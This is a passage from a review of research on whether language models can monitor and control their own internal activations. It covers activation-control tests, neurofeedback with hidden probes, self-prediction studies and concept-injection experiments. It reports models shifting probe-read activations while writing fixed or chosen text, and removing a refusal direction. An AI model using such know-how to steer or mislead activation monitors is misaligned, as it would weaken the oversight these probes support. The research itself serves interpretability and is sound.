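| Axis 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Axis 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Axis 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

The model can only move along a single line. It shifts the same way whichever axis the prompt targets, and it cannot raise axis 1 without also raising axis 2. Yet the test would suggest two controllable dimensions, because axes 1 and 2 pass and axes 3 and 4 fail. If the shared shift mostly affects early components, this model will also reproduce the published pattern, with early components above 1 and late ones below.

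A different comparison can detect this. Reading down a column of the table shows how strongly each prompt moves the same axis. In the illustration the four values in a column are equal, so a prompt aimed at an axis is no better at moving it than any other prompt. Li and colleagues made this comparison and found that the best way to move an early component was usually a prompt aimed at it. For a late component, prompts aimed at other axes usually worked better. (One version of the preprint says the opposite about early components, apparently because a line dropped out and merged two sentences.)

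Prompts aimed at an early component had an advantage, which they would not have if every prompt caused the same shift. The models must therefore have told at least some of the early targets apart and responded to them differently. For late components, the result suggests that any movement is mostly a side effect of shifts along other directions.

### Why selective control can still be overcounted

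Even if every prompt is the best one for its own axis, the number of axes that pass can far exceed the number of dimensions the model controls. Suppose a model's prompts can shift its activations only within a two-dimensional plane. Suppose also that 32 axes, all at right angles to one another, are tilted towards this plane by the same amount, and that their projections onto it point in 32 directions evenly spaced over a half-turn. This arrangement is possible because the full space has many more than two dimensions.

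Now suppose that each prompt shifts the activation along the shadow of its own target. The effect on any other axis is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the two shadows. The absolute value of the cosine averages about 0.64 over these evenly spaced angles, compared with 1 for the target, so the precision is 1/0.64, or about 1.6, for every axis. All 32 axes pass the test, and each responds most strongly to its own prompt, even though the model controls only two dimensions.

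This arrangement is contrived, and nothing suggests that Llama's controllable directions form a plane. A milder version is quite plausible, though. Principal components are at right angles to one another by construction, but the properties a model can change in its writing, such as tone, subject or how blameworthy an act is, each overlap with several components. A model that could adjust ten such properties might well pass the test on more than ten components.

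### Counting independent shifts

A better way to count the dimensions is to take the rank of the complete table of effects, which has a row for each target and a column for each affected axis. The rank is the largest number of independent rows, meaning that none of them is a sum of multiples of the others. In the example with four axes, every row is the same, so the rank is 1, while the precision test gives 2. In the example with the plane, the rank is 2, while the precision test gives 32. In both cases the rank equals the true number of dimensions.

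Changing the axes used to describe the shifts also leaves the table's rank the same, as long as the new axes cover the same space. A single controlled direction therefore counts once, even if it is a mixture of many components.

Researchers would need the signed effects to calculate the rank. For axes other than the target, Li and colleagues emphasise only the magnitudes, because the prompt doesn't specify which way those axes should move. Magnitudes are suitable for judging how selective a prompt is, but they omit the signs needed for the rank. In the plane example, the table of signed effects has rank 2, while the table of magnitudes has rank 32. The average shift in the raw projections would also be a better measure than d, because d divides by a standard deviation that changes from prompt to prompt, which rescales each entry differently.

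Measurement noise is also a problem because it makes almost any table appear to have the highest possible rank, so the researchers would have to count only the shifts that stand out from the noise. For example, they could compute the table's singular values, which measure the strength of its independent patterns. They could then repeatedly shuffle which runs asked for high values and which for low ones, recompute the table each time, and keep only the original singular values that are larger than those from the shuffled data.

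The rank gives only an upper limit on the number of tested dimensions the model controls, so a high rank alone would not demonstrate control. For example, if prompts aimed at axis 1 moved only axis 2, and vice versa, the table would have rank 2 even though the model never did what the prompts asked. To check that the shifts are the requested ones, the researchers would also need the size and sign of each prompt's effect on its target axis.

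The existing experiment cannot yield a count of 32 in this way. It has eight targets at each layer, seven components and one morality axis, and the rank of a table can't exceed its number of rows, so at most eight independent shifts could appear. Confirming the lower end of the published range would take at least 32 targets, and testing the upper end at least 128. Adding more affected axes takes almost no extra work, since one set of recorded activations gives the projection on every axis. But each new target needs its own prompts, so a study with 128 targets would take 16 times as many runs as one with eight.

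## Whether the visible text alone explains the results

Li and colleagues computed their labels from the model's activations, but those activations depend on the text the model reads. On the morality axis, most kind acts get one label and most cruel acts get the other. After reading a few dozen examples, a person could use this pattern to label the next sentence without knowing anything about Llama. If the model does the same, its accuracy shows that it can classify sentences, not that it monitors its own activity.

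This objection may also apply to principal components. Most of them have no obvious meaning, but a reader can pick up part of a pattern without being able to name it. Suppose a reader guesses each sentence's projection from the wording alone, and both the guesses and the true values are normally distributed. If the guesses had a correlation of 0.5 with the true values, capturing only a quarter of the variance, the reader would put 67% of sentences on the correct side of the median. A correlation of 0.9 would give 86%.

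In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel tested how much of the reporting result the text could explain. For the component labels, they trained linear probes on layer 0, the model's input, averaged over each sentence, which roughly records which words the sentence contains. The probes predicted the labels as well as the models did, or better. The words therefore carried enough information to predict the labels, although this doesn't prove that the models relied on that information.

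Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels of human categories before fitting axes to them, so the axes no longer followed any meaning. The models' accuracy then fell almost to the score they would get by always giving the more common answer. The text explanation predicts this drop, but so does slow learning, because an axis fitted to random labels tends to mix hundreds of directions, including faint ones.

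### Privileged access

With the weights fixed, the text determines every activation, so anyone who has the weights and the text can recompute them all. No fact about an activation is available only to the model. A useful definition of privileged access therefore has to limit what the outside observer can see or do.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) define introspection as a process that gives information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to a third party without special knowledge. They give the example of an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can then correctly say whether they have a fever, but so could anyone else who saw the thermometer.

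The example is aimed at a "lightweight" definition that Comsa and Shanahan proposed in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025). On that definition, a model introspects if it describes an internal state accurately and the state helps cause the description. Their own example was a Gemini model that wrote a sentence about elephants and then correctly judged whether its sampling temperature was high or low. Sampling temperature controls how randomly the software picks each next token.

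Song and colleagues repeated the test with two GPT-4 models and two Gemini models. They asked for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second study, each model judged whether its own sentences and those of the other models were written at a low temperature (at most 0.5) or a high one (at least 1.5). The models did no better than chance, and they were no more accurate on their own sentences.

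The second study is weak evidence about self-access in general, because no model could do the task. Temperature is also an unusual target because the software applies it after the network has computed its probabilities, so it affects the activations only through the words it helps select. A model that can't detect its temperature might still be able to report many directions in its residual stream.

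The definition of introspection matters more for the dimension count than the experiment does. Song and colleagues say that the definition could exclude very "low level" states, such as the value of one neuron, because a shortcut to such a value wouldn't intuitively count as introspection. A late principal component might be excluded for the same reason, in which case a model that cannot report component 512 has not failed at introspection.

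### Models that predict themselves and each other

Other models can serve as the third party. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict their own behaviour, such as what the second character of their answer would be if asked to continue a list of animals. The researchers then checked each prediction by running the model on the real prompt.

The researchers fine-tuned one model (trained it further) on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a different model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Both then predicted, without writing out any reasoning, the first model's behaviour on six datasets that neither had seen during fine-tuning.

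| Model to be predicted | Predicting itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama-3.1-70B) |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. A shortage of training examples doesn't seem to explain it either. When Binder and colleagues varied the amount of training, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

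They also changed the behaviour of the self-predicting GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without showing it any examples of predictions about the new behaviour. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

The advantage has limits. Before fine-tuning, the models predicted their own behavior about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. They also failed on properties of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. In predicting whether Llama would change its answer under pressure from the user, Llama scored 74.5% and GPT-4o 76.5%.

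Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, internally computing the answer they would give and then working out the property in question. This requires access to one intermediate result, the prospective answer, which the network computes anyway in order to respond. The results are good evidence that models have privileged access to something internal, but they don't suggest that a model can read an arbitrary internal direction.

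A closely related model is a fairer baseline for comparison than a model from another company. A model resembles itself more than any other model, so it may predict itself best even without special access. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes an earlier study of judgments about language in which similarity between models largely explained the apparent advantage of self-report.

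### One sentence and fifty scores

Aoki and colleagues' *In-Context Neurofeedback* defines a model as having strict privileged access to a quantity if its internal states encode the quantity and an observer who sees only the input and output texts cannot reliably recover it. Li and colleagues' targets fail this test because their prompts contain labelled sentences, which an observer could use to recover the targets. Aoki and colleagues therefore removed these examples.

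In their version, the user tells the model to maximise a score but to output only one specified sentence, which stays the same for all 50 turns. After each reply, a hidden probe reads the model's activations at one layer, and the user reports the resulting score, from 0 to 100. The probe might track sentiment, but the prompt doesn't mention this.

In one condition, the score rises with the probe's estimate that the sentence is positive. In another, it is 100 minus that value, so raising the score requires a shift in the opposite direction. In a third, the scores are random numbers. After each turn, the researchers also ask the model whether the sentence is positive or negative, and they leave this question out of the ongoing conversation.

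The experiment tested two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen3 models at five depths, with about 250 fixed sentences from each of three datasets on sentiment, morality and factual truth. Measuring both the probe's reading and the model's own judgment gave 120 comparisons between the opposite scoring rules. After correction for multiple testing, 45 showed a significant difference in the requested direction.

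| Model | Sentiment (of 10) | Morality (of 10) | Truth (of 10) | Total (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9 | 8 | 2 | 19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| All models | 24 | 13 | 8 | 45 |

All of the effects were small, below 0.5 on both Cohen's d and Cohen's h, a similar measure for proportions. With about 250 sentences under each rule, even a slight shift can be statistically significant. Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models do not demonstrate "reliable control". The conference abstract of *In-Context Neurofeedback* omits the word "reliable", which makes the claim too strong given 45 significant results.

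But some of the 45 may not reflect control. The tests were one-sided, so a p-value close to 1 means the score moved the wrong way. In at least 11 of the 60 tests on the probe's reading, the p-value was above 0.995, while chance alone would produce fewer than one such result. The feedback evidently changes the activations in ways unrelated to following the instruction.

The numbers could have this effect through their tone. At the middle layer, the probe's reading of sentiment rose over the session in all three conditions, even with random scores. Scores would therefore tend to rise when the model is rewarded for positivity and fall when it is rewarded for negativity. If rising scores make the conversation seem more cheerful, the probe's reading would rise further without any attempt by the model to control it. This is speculative, but it would help explain why more than half of the significant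 results involve sentiment.

### How planning could produce implicit control

Li and colleagues also chose the text themselves in their implicit task, and the model's activations still shifted. Aoki and colleagues argue that ordinary planning could explain this. If the requested label marks kind acts, the model prepares to write about one. The researchers then supply a sentence about cheating instead, but the activations at those words can still reflect the plan and raise the projection.

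For this to happen, the model needs no information about its activations and only has to learn from the examples what kind of sentence to write. If this account is right, the shift should probably be largest at the start of the imposed sentence and shrink as more of its words contradict the plan. Li and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens, which would hide this pattern, but they could use the same experiment to report the shift word by word.

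Planning would not invalidate the estimate of 32 to 128 dimensions as a measure of control in the loose sense, because planning is one way a model can shift its activations when prompted to. The objection applies to the further claim that the model monitors those directions.

### What failure with a fixed sentence can show

Aoki and colleagues say that success on their task is sufficient evidence that a model uses privileged access to control its activations. They accept that failure doesn't rule out this capacity, because fixing the output might leave the model too little room to change its activations. But they reply that if the text fully determined the activations, this would show that models can't control them independently of the text. They also point out that people in comparable experiments learn to change their brain activity while looking at a fixed image.

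A sentence's activations depend on its own text and, through attention, on the rest of the conversation. A bigger difficulty is that the model has no good way to experiment. A person in a neurofeedback session can try one mental strategy, remember it, and switch to another if the score falls. The model has fixed weights, always picks its most probable token and writes the same words every time, so each turn adds only another copy of the sentence and another score to the conversation. A model could have access to the relevant direction and still fail because it cannot search for a strategy.

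When Aoki and colleagues told the models that a trained probe computed each score from their internal activations, 38 of the 120 comparisons were significant, slightly fewer than before. Not knowing how the scores were computed therefore does not seem to be the models' main obstacle.

Li and colleagues also write that neurofeedback and in-context learning "serve to quantify, not define, metacognition", and that models might have metacognitive abilities that use neither. This answers the charge that they mistook a classification task for metacognition itself, but it doesn't defend their count of the directions a model can monitor. If an outside reader of the text could do equally well on the same axes, the task measures something other than self-monitoring.

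### Letting another model write the sentences

Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, tested whether another model could control a model's activations as well as the model itself could. On each turn, one model, the writer, produces a sentence to try to raise or lower a score. The score comes from the activations of a second model, the subject, as it processes that sentence. In some sessions the writer and the subject are the same model. If access to its own activations helps, a model should move its own score further than another equally skilled writer could.

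To allow for skill, the researchers estimate how good each writer is at moving scores and how easily each subject's score moves, using only pairs in which the writer and subject are different models. Suppose writers move scores by 5 points on average, one writer does 4 points better than average, and its own score is 1 point harder to move than average. Without special access to itself, it should move its own score by 8 points (5 + 4 − 1). If it moved the score by 12, the extra 4 points would be evidence of self-access.

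Five models took both roles, with 42 scores. Twelve of these scores used random directions within bands of principal components, up to about the 3,000th. The researchers selected these directions to be hard to predict from simple features of the words. On a scale where the middle 98% of ordinary sentences span 100 points, Gemma-4-31B moved its own scores by 24 points after 20 turns and Qwen3.5-27B moved its own by 11. Both moved the other models' scores by similar amounts, and no model was significantly better at moving its own scores. A model can therefore learn from the conversation which sentences raise a score, even when the score has no obvious link to the text.

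Baldelli and colleagues then fixed the sentence, as Aoki and colleagues had, but told the model to maximise the score in some sessions and minimise it in others. They matched each real session with sessions that used random scores. This design cancels any effect of the numbers that doesn't depend on the instruction, such as a cheerful tone. Seven of ten models showed no control. For the other three, scores under the two instructions differed by 1.8, 1.1 and 0.4 points after 30 turns.

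The researchers can't rule out that random scores act differently under the two instructions, but these effects are the best evidence so far that models can shift their activations without choosing the text. The effects are much smaller than those with free writing. The published figures average over all 42 scores, so they don't show which bands of components moved and can't replace the estimate of 32 to 128.

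### Reports that follow an altered belief

Researchers can also keep the text fixed and change the activations directly, as experiments with injected concepts do. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) notes that this rules out the visible text as the source of the report. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues applied this approach to labels like those Li and colleagues used.

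The researchers use prompts that create a conflict between two answers. For example, they might tell the model that the capital of France is New York and then ask it for the capital of France. To measure how strongly the model represents "Paris" while it reasons, they copy an activation into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and check whether the text that follows mentions Paris. The dominance of a belief is the share of layers and positions whose copied activations lead to text that mentions it.

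Each model received 30 prompts labelled with a low, middle or high dominance score, then had to label new ones. On factual questions, Gemma-3-27B was right 42–48% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B 46–54%, against 33% for random guessing. On questions about what a pronoun refers to, Gemma was right 39–43% of the time, and Llama was not significantly better than chance.

These accuracies don't establish self-monitoring. The sorting method produces groups of unequal size, so a model that always named the largest group could beat 33%. The main results also include no comparison with another model reading the same prompts.

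The text probably also reveals a lot about the labels. The researchers say that the labels lack obvious linguistic patterns, but their measurements show that a prompt's wording strongly affects dominance. For Gemma, the typical difference in dominance between the true and false answers was +0.34 when the prompt mentioned the false answer only in passing and −0.35 when it asserted the false answer, and a reader could learn to tell these prompts apart.

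The intervention is more informative because it left the text unchanged. The researchers injected an activation that encoded the false answer while the model read the question. On factual questions, Gemma labelled the false belief "high" in 47% of cases, up from 17%, and "low" in 20%, down from 54%. Its labels for the true belief moved the other way, though by less. Llama's labels also shifted on factual questions but not on pronouns.

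This shows that the labels depend on the model's internal state and change in the appropriate direction, which satisfies the lightweight definition. It doesn't show privileged access, because injecting "New York" could also change a guess based on the wording, much as adding a sentence about New York to the prompt would.

To separate these accounts, researchers could ask a second model to label the first model's beliefs from the same prompts, and inject the false answer into the second model. If the second model's labels shifted as much as the first model's did, the shift would come from how a model reads the question, because the injection would not have changed the first model's beliefs.

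### A reporting test with an outside reader

If the visible text explains the results, the count of dimensions may measure how many directions can be identified from the text. This would explain the pattern across axes. The morality axis follows a distinction that any reader knows. Early components capture the largest differences between sentences, which are likely to include subject, tone and length. Late components may depend on subtle combinations of words that are hard to spot in 256 examples. If so, a dataset with more visible variety would yield a higher count even if the model's access to its activations stayed the same.

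Nobody seems to have run the reporting task with another language model as the baseline, although Binder and colleagues did so for behaviour and Baldelli and colleagues for control. The test would be simple. Researchers would compute labels from model A's activations and give the same prompt to A and to a second model, B. They would then repeat this with labels from B. If acc(A, B) is A's accuracy on B's labels, the average advantage of reading one's own labels is

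[acc(A, A) + acc(B, B) − acc(A, B) − acc(B, A)] / 2

Each model's accuracy as a reader is added once and subtracted once, and so is the accuracy on each model's labels. This cancels any general difference in the models' ability and any difference in how easy the two sets of labels are to predict. If the four accuracies are 70%, 66%, 62% and 64%, the advantage is 5 points. With accuracies near 60%, a study would need about 750 test sentences per axis for each of the four combinations of reader and label source to detect an advantage of this size with 80% power. A study of 128 axes would also need to correct for multiple tests, because about three axes would otherwise show a false advantage.

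The comparison should use several second models, ranging from a close relative of the first to an unrelated model of similar ability. A close relative may have nearly the same activations as the first model, so it could succeed by using its own. If the advantage shrinks steadily as the two models become more alike, similarity explains it better than access does.

If a model does no better than outside readers of the text, the result is hard to interpret when everyone can read the axis from the text, since a model with access to its activations would have no need to use them. It is also hard to interpret when nobody could learn the axis from so few examples. The useful axes are ones where a simple learner with the same number of examples does well from the activations while outside readers do badly. If the learner scores 85%, the readers 60% and the model 70%, the model has closed 40% of the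 gap between the readers and the learner.

Baldelli and colleagues already have a way to look for such axes. They fit a linear map from an independent sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector, to the subject's activations, then take directions from the part of the activations that the map doesn't explain. They have used these directions only to test control, but they could also use them to supply the labels for a reporting task.

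## Which injected concepts a model notices

In concept injection, researchers add a vector that stands for a concept, such as bread, to a model's residual stream and ask the model whether it notices anything. The prompt is the same for every concept, so it doesn't indicate whether they injected a concept or which one.

### Adding a vector that stands for a word

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, introduced this test with nine Claude models. The study first came out in October 2025, together with a shorter summary, Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025). To make the vector for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activation at one layer, on the last token before the reply. He then subtracted the average activation for 100 other words in the same prompt:

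v = h(bread) − average of h(word) over 100 baseline words

The subtraction removes what all such prompts have in common and leaves what is particular to bread. To inject the concept, he added a multiple of this vector at the same layer:

h ← h + αv

The strength α was 1, 2, 4 or 8. At strength 2, the injection is twice as large as the difference between a prompt about bread and an average prompt.

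In the prompt, researchers tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. They then ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues while the model answers.

An injected vector can make a model start writing about bread, for example, and the model could then infer the injection from its own words. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model wrote coherently, named the concept correctly, and claimed to notice a thought before or while naming the concept. Another Claude model judged the answers.

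### A 20% success rate with no false alarms

At strength 2 and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect a thought, so its false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. Opus 4 did about as well. The other models did worse, and their results did not closely follow their general capability.

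The 20% figure is rough. Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of layer and strength, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 34%, and choosing the best combination biases the estimate upwards. A reworded prompt gave a similar result, 18% of 50 trials. With this prompt, the model was supposed to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected concept without claiming to have detected it.

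Opus 4.1 was best at noticing abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", but it had some success with people, countries, objects and verbs too. It often missed weak injections. When injections were very strong, it talked about the concept instead of reporting a thought about it. After an injection of "dust", for example, it described a faint speck of dust. Random vectors worked much less well. Opus 4.1 noticed them only when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then in 9 of 100 trials.

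### Holding a word in mind while writing something else

Lindsey also tested whether models can control their activations. He told them to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while writing a given sentence, and measured the cosine between the activations on the sentence's tokens and the vector for "aquariums". In every model, this vector was present more strongly than the vectors for unrelated words, and more strongly than when he told the model not to think about aquariums. Promising a reward for thinking about them had much the same effect. The difference shrank or vanished when the prompt only included the remark "I often think about aquariums", so mentioning the word approvingly is not enough.

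In Lindsey's experiment, as in Li and colleagues' implicit control task, the model doesn't choose the sentence, but Lindsey's prompt names the target. Nothing in his design suggests the effect would stop at the 50 words he used. If it extends to thousands of words, a model could shift its activations along far more than 32 to 128 directions when the prompt names the target.

Such shifts don't require the model to monitor anything. Lindsey suggests that attention carries some information about the word from the instruction to every later token, and more of it when the instruction marks the word as important.

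### Which of 500 concepts a model detects

Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, measured how detection varies with the injected direction. They injected each of 500 concepts 100 times into Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, at layer 37 of 62 with strength 4. They counted a detection whenever the model coherently claimed to notice a thought, even if it named the wrong concept.

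The model detected 38.2% of injections on average, with no false alarms. It detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 others. If every concept were equally detectable, nearly all the detection rates would fall between 28% and 48%, so detection depends on the vector's direction.

The concepts Gemma detected at high rates tended to be vivid and concrete, such as garlic and scorpions. The ones it never detected included irony and karma, but also pillows, silk and mirrors. By contrast, Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns. This discrepancy may come from the models or from the measures, since Lindsey also required the model to name the concept correctly.

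Macar and colleagues split the concepts into two groups at a detection rate of 32% and took the difference between the groups' average vectors. Vectors further along this axis favour words such as "facts" and "knowledge", and those at the other end favour "confused" and "ambiguous". A concept's projection on the axis explains 31% of the variation in detection rates, while a linear fit to the whole vector explains 44%, so the rest of the vector also helps predict detection.

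Swapping parts of the vectors also showed that both the projection on this axis and the rest of the vector affect detection. When the researchers replaced the projections of well-detected concepts with those of poorly detected ones, the average detection rate fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. When they kept the projections and replaced everything else, the rate fell to 44.4%.

Macar and colleagues also injected the difference between two concepts, A − B, and its opposite, B − A. If the model compared the projection on one axis with a positive threshold, at most one of the two could trigger detection, because their projections have opposite signs. Both triggered detection for 23.3% of pairs of well-detected concepts, compared with 3.2% of pairs of poorly detected ones. A single axis could still explain this result if the model reacted to large deviations in either direction. But after removing the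 main axis, they found three more, at right angles to one another, and injecting in either direction along each one triggered detection. The model is therefore sensitive to at least a few independent directions.

### Many weak signals and one default answer

Macar and colleagues traced detection to two groups of features, which are units that an auxiliary model extracts from the MLP layers. The first group, the "evidence carriers", contains hundreds of thousands of features that respond soon after the injection. Each reacts weakly to a change along its own direction. One responds to geological terms and becomes active after an injection of "granite". Together, the evidence carriers suppress the second group, the "gate" features in later layers, which push the model towards answering "no". If they suppress the gate features enough, the model stops giving this default answer.

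When the researchers reset the 200 strongest gates to the values they have without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead copied the gates' values from injected trials into trials without an injection, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time.

The gates had much less effect on naming. To test naming separately, the researchers began the model's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought, and let the model fill in the concept. The model was right 57.7% of the time, and 46.2% of the time after they reset the gates.

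A low detection rate doesn't prove that the signal is absent, because assistant training teaches models to deny having thoughts. Macar and colleagues partly undid this effect by removing the direction in Gemma's activations that controls refusals. At strength 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Fine-tuning can also raise detection rates. Some of the concepts that Gemma never reports may therefore register internally without changing its answer.

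### A general push towards "yes"

The main objection to these experiments is that an injection may simply make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. A low false-alarm rate doesn't rule this out, because researchers measure false alarms without an injection, when this bias would be absent.

The usual check is to apply the same injection and ask questions whose right answer is "no". In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) ran this check on Llama-3.1-8B, using questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" They measured how far the injection shifted the log-odds of "yes" against "no" for 40 combinations of layer and strength. The shift was almost identical for the detection question and the control questions in every case (correlation 0.999, average difference −0.006), so the model's apparent detection was entirely a change in how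 readily it said "yes".

*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by an overlapping team, reports an apparent accuracy of 97.3% for injections at layer 0 with strength 5. This raw result is misleading because the log-odds of "yes" rose about as much on the controls (3.22) as on the detection question (3.19).

They then used tasks in which a push towards answering "yes" can't improve accuracy. In one, they injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked which sentence it was. Llama chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. In another, it identified which of two sentences had the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Both abilities disappeared when the injection came after roughly the first ten layers.

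So even this small model detects some disturbances. But the task only requires locating the disturbance, and a single measure of how odd each sentence is would be enough. In the earliest layers, where activations are still close to the input words, a large injection may also affect the model much as garbling the sentence would.

One reply to the objection, for larger models, is that Lindsey put 20 control questions to Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers at injection strength 2. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model may be much more certain of its answers to the control questions. Suppose the log-odds of "yes" are −4 on the detection question and −10 on a control question about breathing underwater. An injection that adds 5 to both raises the probability of "yes" to 73% on the detection question but only to 0.7% on the breathing question.

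Measuring the log-odds directly avoids this problem. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) did this in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, using two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In trials where the model had answered "no" despite an injection, the odds of "yes" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. The injection lowered the odds of "yes" on ordinary control questions, so a general push towards "yes" can't explain both results.

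Part of Qwen's detection rate may come from a narrower bias that is harder to exclude, a readiness to agree with strange claims. Lederman and Mahowald also asked Qwen whether another model had received an injection, and at many layers it said "yes" as often as it did about itself. With a strong injection at layer 30, it agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. However, at the layers where Qwen distinguished itself from the other model, it said "yes" to the real detection question more often than to any of these other questions.

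This bias matters most for comparisons between concepts. If the "garlic" vector increases a model's tendency to accept any strange claim more than the "mirrors" vector does, garlic will have a higher detection rate even if the model senses both equally well. A fair ranking would subtract each vector's effect on answers to closely matched control questions.

### Sensing that something is off without knowing what

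Lederman and Mahowald argue that detection is "content-agnostic", meaning that a model can tell that something unusual has happened without knowing what. They injected 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected 3.6% to 53.9% of them and correctly named 1.3% to 13.9%.

Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The other wrong guesses also tended to be more concrete and pleasant than the injected concepts. If the models had partial access to the content, their wrong guesses should instead often be near misses, such as "cake" for "bread".

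On this account, correct names are a by-product of the injection. The vector for "bread" keeps making words about bread more likely, so a model that has already claimed to detect a thought may well say "bread" when it has to fill in the blank. Lederman and Mahowald found three results that fit:

- They replaced the model's earlier reply "Ok" with the concept word, as in "Bread". This helped naming more than detection at every layer. In Qwen, the largest gain was 17.7 percentage points for naming and 11.4 for detection.
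- When they stopped the injection before the model began its answer, Qwen named the concept far less often, while detection did not depend on the continued injection in the same way.
- Correct names came later in the answer than wrong guesses, as if the injection needed time to overcome the default.

The wrong guesses are weaker evidence than these results. They come only from trials where the model failed to name the concept, so they can't show that it lacked access to the concept's content when it named it correctly. Qwen also answers "Name a word" with "apple" 97% of the time, and this unusually strong default could hide a faint signal about the content.

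A content-agnostic detector gives the same signal for every injected concept, but it can still be more sensitive to some concepts than to others. Gemma's detection rates, which range from 0% to 100% depending on the concept, suggest such a difference in sensitivity.

### Naming a concept after the injection has ended

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) give some opposing evidence in *Latent Introspection*. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed a fixed opening exchange, then removed the vector and asked the model about it. The model therefore had to rely on what attention could retrieve from the earlier tokens.

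When the prompt only asked whether an injection had taken place, the model's probability of answering "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without one. When a document explaining how a model could access its earlier activations came before the question, the probability was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one. Injections barely changed the model's answers to easy factual questions, but they shifted its answers to confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points.

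The researchers also asked the model to pick the injected concept from a numbered list of nine. They measured success by mutual information, which is how much the model's answer reveals about the injected concept. With nine concepts, the maximum is log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. The best of 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits, about enough to distinguish perfectly between three equally likely concepts. The model identified "programming" in 99.9% of the trials where it was injected and "death" in 89%, but it never identified "cats" or "bread".

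These figures overstate what the model can report. The researchers measured them at layer 62 of 64 using the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to see which answer scores highest there. Some of the information that was decodable at that layer was lost before the model answered.

Across the 24 prompts, those that improved detection also tended to improve naming (a correlation of 0.68), which suggests a shared ability, but the correlation was not significant in either of two larger models. Lederman and Mahowald object that the test doesn't distinguish recognition of an injected concept from priming. A model could pick "death" from the list only because the earlier injection made that concept more prominent.

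Detection also depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document lowered detection accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, so a count of what a model can detect would hold only for the prompt used to measure it.

### What detection and naming can count

Gemma detected 437 of the 500 concepts at least once, but this doesn't mean it can report 437 directions. Suppose a model measures how far its activation deviates from normal within a space of 300 dimensions, and answers "yes" when the distance passes a threshold. It would detect an injection along any of 300 perpendicular directions, but its answer would reveal only whether the distance passed the threshold.

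The names a model gives to injected concepts can reveal more, because they change with the injected direction. But a model can correctly name more concepts than the number of dimensions it monitors, just as more axes can pass the control test than there are dimensions. If 12 concept vectors project onto a plane like the hour marks on a clock, a model that reads only this plane can name all 12 correctly by picking the concept whose mark has the highest cosine similarity to the injected one.

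As with the control effects, the rank of the full table would give the right count. This table has a row of scores for each injected concept and a column for each possible answer, and its rank is 2. The rank would be reliable only if the scores changed roughly in proportion to the injection, which is doubtful at high strength. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues already measure the probability of each answer for each injected concept, but they use only nine concepts, so the rank can't exceed nine.

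A high rank would not show that the model monitors these directions, because a vector that only makes the model more likely to output the concept's name would also produce a high rank. To test for monitoring, researchers would have to ask the model about something the injection doesn't directly promote, such as which of two concepts they injected more strongly.

### Nameable concepts at unnatural strength

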